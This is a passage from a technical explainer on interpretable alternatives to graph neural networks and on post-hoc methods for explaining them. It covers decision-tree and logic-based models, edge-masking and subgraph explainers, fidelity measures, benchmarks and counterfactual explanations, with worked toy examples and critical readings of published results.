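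The final tree predicted best when it was trained on the true labels. Models built this way from a GCN scored 74% on the PROTEINS benchmark, compared with 72% for the GCN itself. On artificial graphs labelled by a nested formula about proportions, they scored 96%, compared with 81% for the GCN. On BZR, a set of 405 molecules, accuracy rose from 81% to 83%, but the macro F1 score, which gives both classes equal weight, fell from 0.73 to 0.63 because performance on one of the classes got worse.

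On AIDS, a dataset of 2,000 molecules labelled by their activity against HIV, the GCN scored 92%, while one iterated tree scored over 99% by testing only whether the molecule has more than 12 atoms. Because the tree is readable, it is easy to see that a high score on this benchmark is little evidence that a model has learned any chemistry.

### One learned rule, from path to sentence

Another of Pluska and colleagues' models shows how to read an iterated tree. Its training data, BAMultiShapes, is a set of 1,000 artificial graphs. Each is a random network with none, some or all of three shapes attached: a house, a wheel and a grid. The task is to recognise graphs with exactly two of the shapes. The nodes have no informative features, so the trees in the first layer can only count neighbours.

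One of these trees first tests whether a node has more than three neighbours. If it doesn't, the next test is "more than two". If it does, the next test is "more than 11". The model groups two of the leaves, and their paths are

$$\neg(\deg > 3) \wedge (\deg > 2) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (\deg > 3) \wedge \neg(\deg > 11),$$

where $\deg$ is the node's number of neighbours. The path on the left describes nodes with exactly three neighbours, and the path on the right describes nodes with four to 11. Joining them with "or" gives three to 11 neighbours, which in counting logic is

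$$\text{busy}(v) = \exists^{\geq 3} w\, E(v,w) \wedge \neg \exists^{\geq 12} w\, E(v,w).$$

Another first-layer tree has a leaf for nodes that fail both "more than two" and "more than one":

$$\text{quiet}(v) = \neg \exists^{\geq 2} w\, E(v,w).$$

The final tree recognises a graph as having two shapes if it passes two tests on these groups:

$$\frac{|\{v : \text{busy}(v)\}|}{|V|} > 0.312 \;\;\wedge\;\; \exists^{\geq 15} v\; \text{quiet}(v),$$

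where $|V|$ is the number of nodes. As a sentence, the rule is: "The graph has exactly two shapes if more than 31.2% of its nodes have between three and 11 neighbours and at least 15 nodes have no more than one." In a graph of 40 nodes, the average size, this means at least 13 busy nodes and at least 15 quiet ones.

The rule was right on every test graph, and it faithfully describes how the model makes predictions. But houses, wheels and grids don't appear in it. It works because attaching shapes changes how many neighbours the nodes have in these particular graphs. Adding a few loose nodes to a graph could change the prediction without changing the shapes. A reader can see this weakness in the formula but not in a GNN with the same accuracy.

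### An additive model with a curve for distance

The team behind TREE-G also built the Graph Neural Additive Network (GNAN), which extends the generalized additive model to graphs. Its score for node $i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_k \sum_j \rho\big(d(i,j)\big)\, f_k(x_{jk}),$$

where $x_{jk}$ is feature $k$ of node $j$ and $d(i,j)$ is the number of steps between nodes $i$ and $j$. Small neural networks learn a curve $f_k$ for each feature and one curve $\rho$ for distance. GNAN can also divide each term by the number of nodes at that distance. For a whole-graph prediction, it adds up the nodes' scores. With ten features, the whole model fits into 11 plots.

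Suppose missed payments are the bank's only feature, with $f(m) = m$, and $\rho$ is 1 for the applicant, 0.5 at one step and 0.2 at two. Applicant 4 has a clean record, shares edges with applicants 2 and 3, and is two steps from applicant 1. The score is

$$1 \times 0 + 0.5 \times (0 + 1) + 0.2 \times 2 = 0.9.$$

Applicant 3 contributes 0.5 and applicant 1 contributes 0.4. Both shares are exact.

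GNAN can't represent interactions. For example, it gives accounts C and D the same score because both have two flagged accounts two steps away. It also fails on the two graphs of four applicants from the previous section, because it adds up income and debt separately. Unlike a standard GNN, though, it can tell a ring of six nodes from two triangles, because only the ring has nodes three steps apart.

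GNAN's creators reported accuracy on a par with opaque GNNs, but others have had trouble reproducing it. When Geng and colleagues ran the published code, training never converged. On NCI1, the model took about nine hours and scored 52.1%, little better than guessing. GNAN's creators confirmed that the code is numerically sensitive but couldn't supply the original settings. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of what the formula can achieve, but they matter to anyone who wants to use it.

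### LogiX-GIN: a GNN with logic layers

*On Logic-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Ragno, Plantevit and Robardet, 2025) presents LogiX-GIN, a GNN that modifies the layers of GIN so that people can convert them into rules. *On Logic-Based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Ragno, 2025) traces the idea to an earlier logic layer called TELL.

A unit in a logic layer gives each of its true-or-false inputs a weight and switches on if the total passes a threshold. Suppose the inputs are "flagged", "new" and "foreign", with weights 3, 2 and 2 and a threshold of 3.5. No single input is enough, but any two are, so the unit is equivalent to

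$$(\text{flagged} \wedge \text{new}) \vee (\text{flagged} \wedge \text{foreign}) \vee (\text{new} \wedge \text{foreign}).$$

The conversion is exact, so the rule is faithful to the unit, but it may be very long. For example, a unit that needs any 10 of 20 inputs has 184,756 combinations.

LogiX-GIN still passes messages, so it can't distinguish graphs that the 1-WL test can't. Palumbo, Ragno and colleagues point out in *LogiX-Me* that LogiX-GIN's rules can use only properties of single nodes, so they miss edge features such as the type of a chemical bond. Their new model is meant to let rules use edge features too.

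Geng and colleagues, whose own model competes with LogiX-GIN, measured LogiX-GIN's accuracy at 79.0% on Mutagenicity, 77.6% on NCI1 and 100% on BAMultiShapes. They warn that rules based on neighbour counts can misclassify a tree-shaped pattern as a house. Extracting rules from a five-layer version took more than ten hours on a high-end graphics card. They used two layers instead, then filtered and translated the output by hand.

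### SymGraph: a vocabulary built from neighbourhoods

Geng and colleagues call their model SymGraph. It contains no neural network and works like an automated form of propositionalization:

1. Cut out the neighbourhood of every node, up to one or two steps away.
2. Compute a code for the shape of each neighbourhood, and group the nodes and edges in it that play the same role.
3. For each shape, train a decision tree on the features found in each role. A shape together with one leaf of its tree is a pattern.
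4. Count how often each pattern occurs in each graph, and put the counts in a table.
5. Train an ordinary decision tree on the table.

One pattern from BBBP, a set of molecules labelled by whether they can enter the brain from the blood, requires an oxygen atom in one role and at least two carbon-carbon bonds among the four bonds in another. Chemists already describe molecules with patterns like this. In the Mutagenicity dataset, SymGraph found nitro groups, nitroso groups and three-atom rings, all of which earlier research had linked to mutations.

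The main choice in training is how many leaves to give each shape's tree. More leaves make finer distinctions but add columns to the table. SymGraph chooses these numbers with an evolutionary search, which starts with 100 random combinations, then mixes and alters the best ones over five generations. To save time, it trains one large tree per shape beforehand and looks up the results for the smaller versions.

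SymGraph can also replace the final tree with a random forest, which combines many trees. Geng and colleagues report these accuracies in per cent:

| Model | PROTEINS | Mutagenicity | NCI1 | BBBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 68.5 | 83.0 | 81.2 | 87.7 |
| LogiX-GIN | 72.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 85.1 |
| SymGraph, one final tree | 72.9 | 81.4 | 76.8 | 87.1 |
| SymGraph, random forest | 78.9 | 84.8 | 84.7 | 89.5 |

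The forest is the most accurate model on all four datasets, but Geng and colleagues themselves call it a "gray-box". The readable version is less accurate than GIN on three of the four, by 4.4 points on NCI1. On the fourth, IMDB-BINARY, a set of networks of film actors, it scored 74.5% and GIN scored 69.5%. The claims that SymGraph is readable and that it is more accurate than GNNs on molecules therefore mostly apply to different versions of the model.

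Geng and colleagues also claim that SymGraph trains 10 to 100 times faster than self-explaining GNNs, but the speedup depends on which model it is compared with. On NCI1, SymGraph took 380 seconds on an ordinary processor, while LogiX-GIN took 15,840, about 42 times as long. Across the four datasets in the table, LogiX-GIN took 21 to 60 times as long as SymGraph. KerGNN, which is also self-explaining, took 1,010 seconds on NCI1, less than three times as long as SymGraph. GIN took 1,190 seconds, under a stopping rule that allowed up to 3,000 passes through the data.

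### Does SymGraph go beyond 1-WL?

Geng and colleagues say they have proved that SymGraph is strictly more powerful than the 1-WL (Weisfeiler-Leman) test. Yet it computes its shape codes by Weisfeiler-Leman hashing, which turns the labels from that same test into a short code.

The two facts are compatible in simple cases. In both the ring of six and the two triangles, a node's one-step neighbourhood contains the node and its two neighbours, but those neighbours share an edge only in the triangles. Weisfeiler-Leman labels differ between these three-node graphs, so SymGraph separates the ring from the triangles. It can do this because it cuts out the neighbourhood first, which exposes edges between neighbours that ordinary message passing doesn't record.

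However, the proof assumes that different neighbourhoods always get different codes, which Weisfeiler-Leman hashing doesn't guarantee. Suppose one new node is joined to every node of the ring, and another to every node of the two triangles. In both graphs, every node is then within two steps of every other, so each two-step neighbourhood is the entire graph. 1-WL can't distinguish the graphs, because each has a centre with six neighbours and six outer nodes with three neighbours each. SymGraph therefore gives them the same codes at two steps, the setting used for molecules in its main tests. It would separate them at one step, so in this case using larger neighbourhoods makes the model less able to tell graphs apart.

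The word "strictly" also implies that SymGraph can separate everything that 1-WL can, which isn't true when it classifies single nodes. For accounts C and D, the four accounts two steps away all play the same role, so SymGraph records only that two of the four are flagged. It doesn't record that C's two flagged accounts share a neighbour, so it produces the same pattern for C and D, which 1-WL and a two-round GNN can tell apart.

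Another part of the proof is the claim that GNNs can't distinguish which structural role a feature belongs to. This argument is based on messages from a single round, but the difference often appears in later rounds. SymGraph therefore exceeds 1-WL on some graphs and falls short of it on others.

The three pairs of examples used so far give a rough map of what each design can separate, assuming that training finds the right tests:

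| Design | Ring or two triangles | Account C or D | The two graphs of four applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GNN | No | Yes | Yes |
| TILDE | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TREE-G | With three-step walks | Yes | Yes |
| GraphChef, iterated trees, LogiX-GIN | No | Yes | Yes |
| GNAN | Yes | No | No |
| SymGraph | Yes | No | Yes |

TREE-G needs three-step walks to count triangles. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues found that walks of up to two steps were enough for good accuracy. But with that limit, TREE-G can't separate the ring from the triangles, because every node in both graphs has four two-step walks ending at it, two of which also start there.

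### How large the rules grow

Rules can still be long after the missing vocabulary is restored. In an iterated tree, each layer can refer to groups defined in the layer below. A tree two tests deep has up to three tests, each of which may depend on three tests in the layer below. Written out in full, one formula can contain nine basic tests after two layers and 27 after three. For the BZR and PROTEINS datasets, Pluska and colleagues' models often contained more than ten trees, and the researchers left interpreting them to future work.

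Nested rules are hard to read even when they are short. The artificial formula that iterated trees predicted with 96% accuracy was "at least half the nodes have at least half of their neighbours with more than six neighbours". The learned models never recovered this formula, and approximated it with something more complicated. Naming the intermediate groups helps, as "busy" and "quiet" did above, but someone has to choose the names, and a poorly chosen name would mislead readers even if the rule were faithful.

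SymGraph's rules have two levels. For most of the molecule datasets, the search limited the final tree to 48 leaves, so a typical path has five or six tests. Each test counts a pattern, and each pattern has its own path through a tree of up to 16 leaves. If the final path has six tests and each pattern's path has four, explaining one prediction takes about 24 feature conditions and six shapes.

The correct rule is known for the artificial dataset BAMultiShapes, where a graph belongs to one class if it contains exactly two of the three shapes house, wheel and grid. SymGraph's tree of depth five produced three alternatives for this class, each with five conditions on numbered patterns. To read them, Geng and colleagues had to match three of the patterns to the house, three to the wheel and two to the grid. They report that the exact rule needs a tree of depth ten, which could have up to 1,024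 leaves. They could check the match because they already knew the correct rule, which a chemist studying new molecules wouldn't know.

GNAN avoids the problem by leaving out interactions, so its size depends only on the number of features. TILDE, TREE-G and SymGraph can all produce small models when a few connections decide the outcome. The AIDS and BAMultiShapes rules, however, were short because the data allowed a shortcut.

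### Which models can replace a GNN

TILDE, TREE-G, GNAN and SymGraph learn directly from the data, so an organisation can use them instead of a GNN. LogiX-GIN is a GNN with restricted layers, and its rules come from the layers that make the prediction. Ragno and colleagues also have a method called LogiX, which approximates the predictions of an already trained GNN and so only describes that GNN.

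GraphChef and iterated trees start from a GNN but can make predictions without it. Pluska and colleagues intend their trees to be used this way. The GNN may not be necessary, because iterated trees trained only on the true labels scored 100% on AIDS, 81% on BZR and 71% on PROTEINS, all close to the scores of the versions that learned from a GNN.

The same trees are much less convincing as descriptions of the original network. On PROTEINS, trees trained to imitate the GCN matched its predictions on 84% of the test graphs, while GIN, a separately trained network with a different design, matched them on 90%.

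## Explaining graph neural networks after training

An organisation that already relies on a GNN, or can only query one that somebody else owns, may have no use for a replacement. It needs to know how that particular network makes its predictions, and iterated trees may approximate the network too loosely to show this. Researchers have therefore built post-hoc methods specifically for GNNs. Most look for the nodes, edges or features behind one prediction, and a few look for rules that describe the whole network.

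### Surrogates for graphs

LIME fits a simple model to slightly altered copies of the input. The copies and the model are both easy to choose for a loan application, but Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* that neither choice is clear for a graph. An edge is either present or absent, so it can't be changed slightly the way an income can. Removing one guarantee changes only one edge, yet it may cut an applicant off from everyone else. A linear rule over the edges may also be a poor surrogate, because it can't represent a pattern such as a triangle. Three methods from 2020 deal with these problems in different ways.

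Huang, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *GraphLIME*, don't alter the graph at all. To explain the prediction for one node, they collect the nodes up to $N$ edges away and treat the GNN's predictions for them as data. For each feature $k$, they compute a matrix $K^{(k)}$ of how similar every pair of these nodes is in that feature. Another matrix, $L$, holds the similarity of every pair's predictions. After centring and rescaling the matrices, GraphLIME finds the weights $\beta_k$ that minimise

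$$\tfrac12 \Big\| L - \sum_k \beta_k K^{(k)} \Big\|^2 + \rho \sum_k \beta_k, \qquad \beta_k \geq 0.$$

A feature gets a large weight if nodes with similar values for it also get similar predictions. The penalty $\rho$ pushes the other weights to zero, and if two features carry the same information, one usually drops out. This surrogate can capture curved relations that a linear rule misses. *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC* (2023) adds that the optimization problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a poor solution and the results are stable.

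But GraphLIME only ranks features. Applicant 4 in the bank's network has a clean record but gets a bad score because of other people's missed payments. GraphLIME could show that missed payments matter, but not whose they are or which guarantees connect them to applicant 4. If predictions depend only on the connections, it has no informative features to rank. *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC* extends the method to score nodes. GraphLIME also doesn't test how the prediction would change if applicant 4's surroundings changed, so a feature can score highly just because it varies with the predictions in that neighbourhood.

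*RelEx* (Zhang, Defazio and Ramesh, 2020) samples connected pieces of the neighbourhood by starting at the node and following each edge with a fixed probability, so closer nodes appear more often. It runs the original model on every piece, trains a second GNN to imitate the outputs, and uses the second GNN's gradients to work out which edges matter. Because RelEx needs only the original model's outputs, it can explain relational models that have no gradients. However, the second GNN is as opaque as the network it imitates, and Yuan and colleagues argue that the extra layer of approximation makes the explanation less trustworthy.

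Vu and Thai (2020), in *PGM-Explainer*, fit a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where the probability of each variable depends on the variables that point to it. The method has four steps:

1. Pick nodes at random, replace their features with the average over all nodes, and run the GNN.
2. Record which nodes' features changed and which nodes' predictions changed significantly.
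3. Repeat this many times, then discard nodes whose records are statistically unrelated to the prediction being explained.
4. Search for a Bayesian network that fits the remaining records well with few parameters.

In one example, the surrogate gave a 47.2% probability that a node had its predicted role with no information about its surroundings, and 65.8% given the record of one neighbour. Unlike a linear surrogate, it can also show that one node matters only in combination with another. Its main limitation is that it changes only features, not edges, so it can't show which connections the GNN used.

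### Learning a mask over the edges

GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues introduced in 2019, works on the original GNN directly. It looks for a small subgraph $G_S$ that tells as much as possible about the prediction $Y$, measured by their mutual information:

$$I(Y; G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G_S).$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the prediction, and $H(Y \mid G_S)$ is the uncertainty that remains when the GNN sees only the subgraph. The choice of subgraph doesn't affect $H(Y)$, so the task is to make the second term small. Trying every subgraph is hopeless, since 30 edges already have about a billion subsets. GNNExplainer instead gives each edge a mask value between 0 and 1, and minimises

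$$-\log f_y\big(A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\big) + \lambda \sum_{u,v} \sigma(M)_{uv}.$$

Here $f_y$ is the probability that the GNN gives to its original prediction, $\sigma$ squeezes each entry of $M$ into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies each edge by its mask value. The penalty $\lambda$ favours small explanations. A further penalty, left out here, pushes values towards 0 or 1. The steps are:

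1. Give every edge near the node a random mask value.
2. Multiply the edges by their mask values and run the GNN.
3. Adjust the mask values to reduce the loss, without changing the GNN's own parameters.
4. Repeat until the loss settles, and report the edges with the highest values.

A second mask does the same for features.

The toy GNN from the first section gives applicant 4 a final value of 5. Of this, 2 comes from applicant 1 through applicant 2, 2 comes directly from applicant 3, and 1 comes from applicant 3 through applicant 2. With a mask value $m$ on each edge, applicant 4's value becomes

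$$2\,m_{12}m_{24} + 2\,m_{34} + m_{23}m_{24}.$$

For simplicity, suppose the method maximises this value minus a penalty of 0.8 for each unit of mask. If all the mask values start at 0.5, they rise to 1 and the explanation is the whole graph, with a score of 5 − 3.2 = 1.8. If they start at 0.2, three of them fall to 0, leaving only the edge between applicants 3 and 4, with a score of 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. The search gets stuck there because raising any one of the other three values lowers the score. With a penalty between 1 and 2 per unit, the single edge is the best answer, and above 2 the best answer is to keep no edges.

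GNNExplainer's explanations can therefore depend on its starting values and settings, much as LIME's do. Its masks can also give an edge a weight between 0 and 1. The GNN wasn't trained on such edges, so they may add new information instead of only removing some. Yuan and colleagues call this the "introduced evidence" problem.

PGExplainer trains one mask generator that it reuses across graphs. For each edge, it joins the lists of numbers that the GNN computes for the two end nodes, and a small neural network turns the combined list into the probability of keeping the edge. During training, PGExplainer draws masks that are almost entirely zeros and ones, runs the GNN on the masked graphs, and rewards masks that preserve the predictions. It can then score the edges of a new graph without optimising again. Sharing one generator also makes its explanations more consistent across graphs. But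 the generator is opaque, and if it learns a systematic error, that error will affect every explanation.

### Searching for a connected subgraph

High-scoring edges may be scattered across a graph, which makes them hard to read as a pattern. SubgraphX avoids this by considering only connected subgraphs. Each branch of its search starts with the full graph and removes one node at a time until the remaining piece is small enough to report. There are too many branches to try them all, so SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, which returns most often to the branches that have scored well so far.

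SubgraphX scores a candidate subgraph by its Shapley value, counting the subgraph as one player and each nearby node as another. Suppose it has to explain applicant 4's value with a subgraph of three applicants, and removing an applicant also removes that applicant's edges. The triangle of 2, 3 and 4 gives applicant 4 a value of 3 by itself. If applicant 1 is already there, adding the triangle raises the value from 0 to 5. The triangle's score is the average of 3 and 5, which is 4. The chain of 1, 2 and 4 adds 2 by itself and 5 when applicant 3 is already there. Its score is 3.5, so SubgraphX would report the triangle.

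Scoring a subgraph as a unit avoids the error of testing one edge at a time. Deleting the toy network's four edges separately lowers applicant 4's value by 2, 3, 2 and 1, a total of 8, although the value was only 5. The total is too high because some information needs two edges to reach applicant 4, so each of those edges gets credit for all of it. Adding edges separately gives them too little credit, because the edge between 1 and 2 and the edge between 2 and 4 each add nothing alone but add 2 together.

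Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, give the example of a nitro group, whose bonds contribute more together than the sum of their separate contributions. Their method, SeeExplainer, divides the graph into groups around its best-connected nodes, then removes whole groups to see how much each matters. This takes fewer tests than SubgraphX's search, but the division depends only on the graph's shape, not on which atoms the nodes are or how the GNN uses them, so it could split a nitro group in two.

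### Explaining the whole network

Global methods try to describe how a GNN behaves for a whole class, so an auditor does not have to read many local explanations.

XGNN trains a generator to build a graph that the GNN assigns to a chosen class with high probability. The generator adds one edge at a time and gets a reward based on the GNN's prediction. It can follow rules, such as a limit on how many bonds an atom may have. The finished graph shows what the GNN responds to most strongly, but such a graph may not exist in reality.

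GLGExplainer (2023) starts from local explanations, such as the subgraphs that PGExplainer selects. It groups similar ones around typical examples and learns a logical formula over the groups, such as "house and wheel, but no grid". Errors in the local explanations therefore carry over into the formula. GraphTrail (2024) uses Shapley values instead of a local explainer to choose informative subgraphs, then searches for a formula that reproduces the GNN's predictions.

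These methods suit collections of small graphs with recurring motifs, such as molecules. Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GNNXEMPLAR*, argue that they transfer poorly to predictions about single nodes in a large network, where two neighbourhoods are almost never identical. Their own method, GnnXemplar, looks for typical nodes instead of repeated motifs:

1. For each class, find nodes to which many other nodes of that class are similar, judging by the numbers the GNN attaches to them.
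2. Choose a few of these nodes, called exemplars, that together represent as many others as possible.
3. Give a large language model summaries of nodes that an exemplar represents and of nodes that it doesn't, and ask for a short program that separates them.
4. Return the program's mistakes to the language model for revision until the program is accurate enough, then have it translated into a plain-language rule.

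A node belongs to the class if it satisfies any of the exemplars' rules. To compare this with three older methods, Armgaan and colleagues cut out the neighbourhood of each node and treated it as a separate graph. They measured fidelity in the sense used for surrogates, as the share of test nodes where the rules and the GNN agreed. These are their results on four of the eight datasets:

| Method | Citeseer | Amazon-ratings | Minesweeper | BA-Shapes |
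|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNInterpreter | 0.50 | Not applicable | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| GCNeuron | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| GLGExplainer | No rule found | No rule found | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| GnnXemplar | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

GCNeuron and GLGExplainer ran out of memory on some of the larger networks. GraphTrail wasn't in the test because it requires nodes with discrete labels.

A lack of repeated neighbourhoods can't be the only reason the older methods did badly. BA-Shapes is an artificial network with many copies of the same five-node house attached, and its nodes have no features that could make the copies differ. The task is to say which part of a house a node belongs to. The rule "this neighbourhood contains a house" can't separate the roof from the floor, so methods that look for motifs were at a disadvantage.

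GnnXemplar's scores also call for some caution, because the summaries given to the language model include the classes that the GNN predicted for each node's neighbours. In a citation network, where papers mostly cite papers on the same topic, a rule like "most of its neighbours are classified as neural-network papers" will usually give the right answer. But this rule explains one of the GNN's predictions by its other predictions, without explaining what those were based on.

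The rules can still reveal faults in the GNN. In a network of users of a question-answering site, inactive users mostly connect to active ones, but GnnXemplar's rule described inactive users as connected to one another. Armgaan and colleagues checked the GNN's predictions and found that the rule described them accurately, because the GNN was wrongly classifying the neighbours of inactive users as inactive too.

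### Sufficient and necessary explanations

To judge whether a selected subgraph is faithful, researchers usually ask whether it is sufficient and whether it is necessary. An explanation is sufficient if the GNN makes the same prediction from the selected part alone. It is necessary if the prediction changes when that part is missing. Yuan and colleagues give a measure for each:

$$\text{Fidelity}^- = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \Big(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i^{m_i})_{y_i}\Big),$$

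$$\text{Fidelity}^+ = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \Big(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i^{1-m_i})_{y_i}\Big).$$

Here, $N$ is the number of graphs, and $f(G_i)_{y_i}$ is the probability the GNN assigns to its original prediction $y_i$ for graph $G_i$. The graph $G_i^{m_i}$ contains only the explanation, and $G_i^{1-m_i}$ contains the rest of $G_i$. A sufficient explanation has a Fidelity-minus near zero, and a necessary one has a high Fidelity-plus.

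Suppose the toy GNN multiplies applicant 4's final value by 0.15 to get a probability of default. With the full graph, the predicted probability is 5 × 0.15 = 0.75.

| Edges in the explanation | Explanation alone | Everything else | Fidelity-minus | Fidelity-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 2–4, 3–4 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 1–2, 2–4, 3–4 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

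The two-edge explanation is necessary, because applicant 4 has no connections without those edges. But it is far from sufficient, because it omits the edge that brings in applicant 1's missed payments. An explanation containing the whole graph would score perfectly on both measures, so Yuan and colleagues recommend comparing methods only on explanations of similar size.

The group that built SubgraphX compared it with other explanation methods, limiting explanations to about 30% of each graph. SubgraphX had the highest Fidelity-plus on five of six datasets. On the BBBP molecules, it scored 0.45, compared with 0.12 for a random selection and 0.11 for GNNExplainer. These figures are now mainly of historical interest.

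The results on BA-2Motifs show how far the two measures can diverge. Every graph in this dataset contains either a house shape or a five-node ring, which determines its label. PGExplainer's selections had the best Fidelity-minus of any method on this dataset, at 0.02. Yet removing them lowered the GNN's confidence by only 0.11, while removing a random selection lowered it by 0.49. The rest of the graph may have contained enough evidence for the same prediction. The GNN's predictions may also have been unreliable once parts of the graph were missing.

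### Graphs the network has never seen

Both fidelity measures, and every method that deletes or masks edges, depend on the GNN's output for altered graphs. A GNN trained on whole molecules has not been trained on isolated nitro groups or molecules with a ring removed, so its output for such graphs is unreliable. If its confidence falls after a deletion, the missing part may have been important, or the remaining graph may just be too different from the training data. The same problem affects LIME's altered images, but it is worse for graphs because removing one edge can change the neighbourhoods of many nodes.

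Zheng and colleagues proposed robust fidelity in 2024 to keep the test graphs closer to the originals. To test whether an explanation is necessary, they remove only a random fraction $\alpha_1$ of its edges. To test whether it is sufficient, they keep the whole explanation and a random fraction $\alpha_2$ of the other edges. They average the change in the GNN's output over many random draws. The ordinary measures are the special case where $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$. For the two-edge explanation in the table, removing each edge with probability one half gives applicant 4 an output of 0.75, 0.45, 0.30 or 0, depending on the draw. The average output is 0.375, so the robust Fidelity-plus is $0.75 - 0.375 = 0.375$, compared with 0.75 under the ordinary measure.

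Smaller changes give more believable outputs but a weaker signal. If a graph contains the same evidence twice, removing a few edges from one copy may not affect the output. The choice of fractions could also change which of two explanations ranks higher.

*NICE* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to masking itself. Edge-masking methods usually multiply each edge's message by its mask value, which makes the message smaller as well as less informative. If an edge carries 20% of the total squared size of the messages in a layer, a mask value of 0.5 reduces that total by 15%, since $0.2 \times (1 - 0.5^2) = 0.15$. The loss tends to build up from layer to layer, so a change in the prediction may partly result from unusually weak messages.

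To check that bad explanations weren't to blame, Luo and colleagues masked graphs using the known correct explanation. The GNN's internal numbers still differed clearly from those for the original graphs, and the gap in message size grew with depth, so choosing better edges would not remove the problem.

Their own method, NICE, blends each message $m$ with random noise $\varepsilon$ of the same length:

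$$\sqrt{\rho}\; m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\varepsilon.$$

The message is intact at $\rho = 1$ and pure noise at $\rho = 0$, but its expected squared length is the same for every value of $\rho$. Luo and colleagues report that NICE ranked the correct edges 7.57% better on average than the best competing method across eight benchmarks. Keeping the size constant removes one source of error. However, the GNN was also never trained on messages that point in random directions, so the noise replaces one kind of unfamiliar input with a milder one.

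### Comparing explanations with a known answer

Researchers can avoid damaging graphs by using the plausibility test from the first section, which compares an explanation with a known pattern. Faber and colleagues argued in 2021 that such comparisons are often misleading. They described several ways for the known pattern and the GNN's actual grounds to come apart:

- The GNN may treat one class as the default, and predict it whenever it finds no evidence for the other. Nothing in the graph then explains a default prediction.
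- The graph may contain more evidence than the GNN needs, so that a faithful explanation covers only part of the known pattern.
- A weak GNN may not use the pattern at all.

They also warned that on some benchmarks a trivial explanation, such as "the nearest nodes", matches the known pattern well.

Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, tried to build a benchmark without these faults. They took 50,000 real molecules from ChEMBL, a public database, and set seven tasks whose answers follow directly from the structure. One task is to determine whether a molecule contains boron, and another is to determine whether it has more than four rings. If a molecule contains boron, the explanation should single out the boron atom. If it doesn't, no atom matters more than any other, so the explanation should score them all about equally. The benchmark gives such an explanation 1 if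 no score stands out and 0 if any does. Most earlier benchmarks had ignored this second case, known as a default prediction.

The explanations came from a GIN that solved most of the tasks almost perfectly. The table shows average scores over the tasks. "Located" is a ranking score for molecules that contain the pattern, where 0.5 is chance. "Even" is the share of the other molecules whose explanations were even.

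| Method | Atoms: located | Atoms: even | Bonds: located | Bonds: even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| PGExplainer | – | – | 0.37 | 0.05 |

Saliency and guided backpropagation come from image recognition and score each part of the input using the gradient of the output. They located the important atoms much better than GNNExplainer, which was designed for graphs. But they also highlighted atoms in about half or more of the molecules where no atom should have stood out. GNNExplainer did better on those molecules, but it located patterns only slightly better than chance, so its scores may be similar across atoms only because they are uninformative.

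Proszewska and colleagues argue that the GIN's accuracy suggests it used the right chemistry. This argument is convincing for boron, because nothing else in the molecule determines the answer. It is weaker for rings of more than six atoms, where the GIN scored 93.0. Only 5.5% of the molecules contain such a ring, so always answering "no" would score about 92 if the measure weights the classes by size. Explanations for that task may have failed to find large rings because the GIN had barely learned to detect them.

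PGExplainer's results also vary between studies. Luo and colleagues used four tasks that appear to be the same as the other study's, and scored the overlap between the selected and correct edges from 0 to 100. PGExplainer beat a random selection on all four tasks. For indoles, a type of double ring, it scored 46.7 and the random selection scored 29.5. In the same study, GNNExplainer scored 25.9 at finding benzene rings, below the random selection's 30.8. Because the two studies used different measures and settings, they don't show which method is better. They do show that one benchmark score is a poor guide to how a method will perform when another team tests it.

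An explanation that matches the known pattern may still change when the graph changes only slightly. GNNX-Bench (Kosan et al., 2024) compared many explanation methods that alter graphs and found that noise in the data made all of them unstable.

### What would have changed the prediction

A counterfactual explanation of a GNN's prediction is a slightly edited version of the input graph that gets a different prediction. Earlier methods could only delete edges, so they missed cases where adding an edge would change the prediction. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) gives the example of a GNN that predicts whether two drugs are safe together from a network of known interactions. A counterfactual might show that the prediction would change to "unsafe" if one of them also interacted with a third drug. That would be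 a reason to investigate if a patient already takes the third drug.

Villia and colleagues compared five published methods with a brute-force search that tried every combination of up to two deletions and two additions. On BBBP, whose molecules have about 25 bonds on average, they found:

| Method | Share of molecules with a counterfactual | Average edits |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force search | 0.65 | 1.6 |
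| CF² | 0.22 | 2.1 |
| RSGG-CE | 0.34 | 4.7 |
| GIST | 0.38 | 28.0 |
| D4Explainer | 0.90 | 10.5 |
| GCFExplainer | 1.00 | 16.8 |

The averages cover only the molecules for which a method succeeded. Brute force found more counterfactuals than three of the published methods, with fewer edits than any of them, but it is too slow for large graphs. D4Explainer and GCFExplainer succeeded more often, but they changed a large part of the molecule. GIST made more edits than a typical molecule has bonds, so its counterfactuals hardly explain the original.

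Many counterfactuals also contain unnecessary edits. On Cora, a citation network, CF-GNNExplainer changed the prediction for every node by deleting fewer than three edges on average. But when Villia and colleagues applied only some of each counterfactual's edits, the prediction still changed in 93% of cases, so fewer edits would have been enough.

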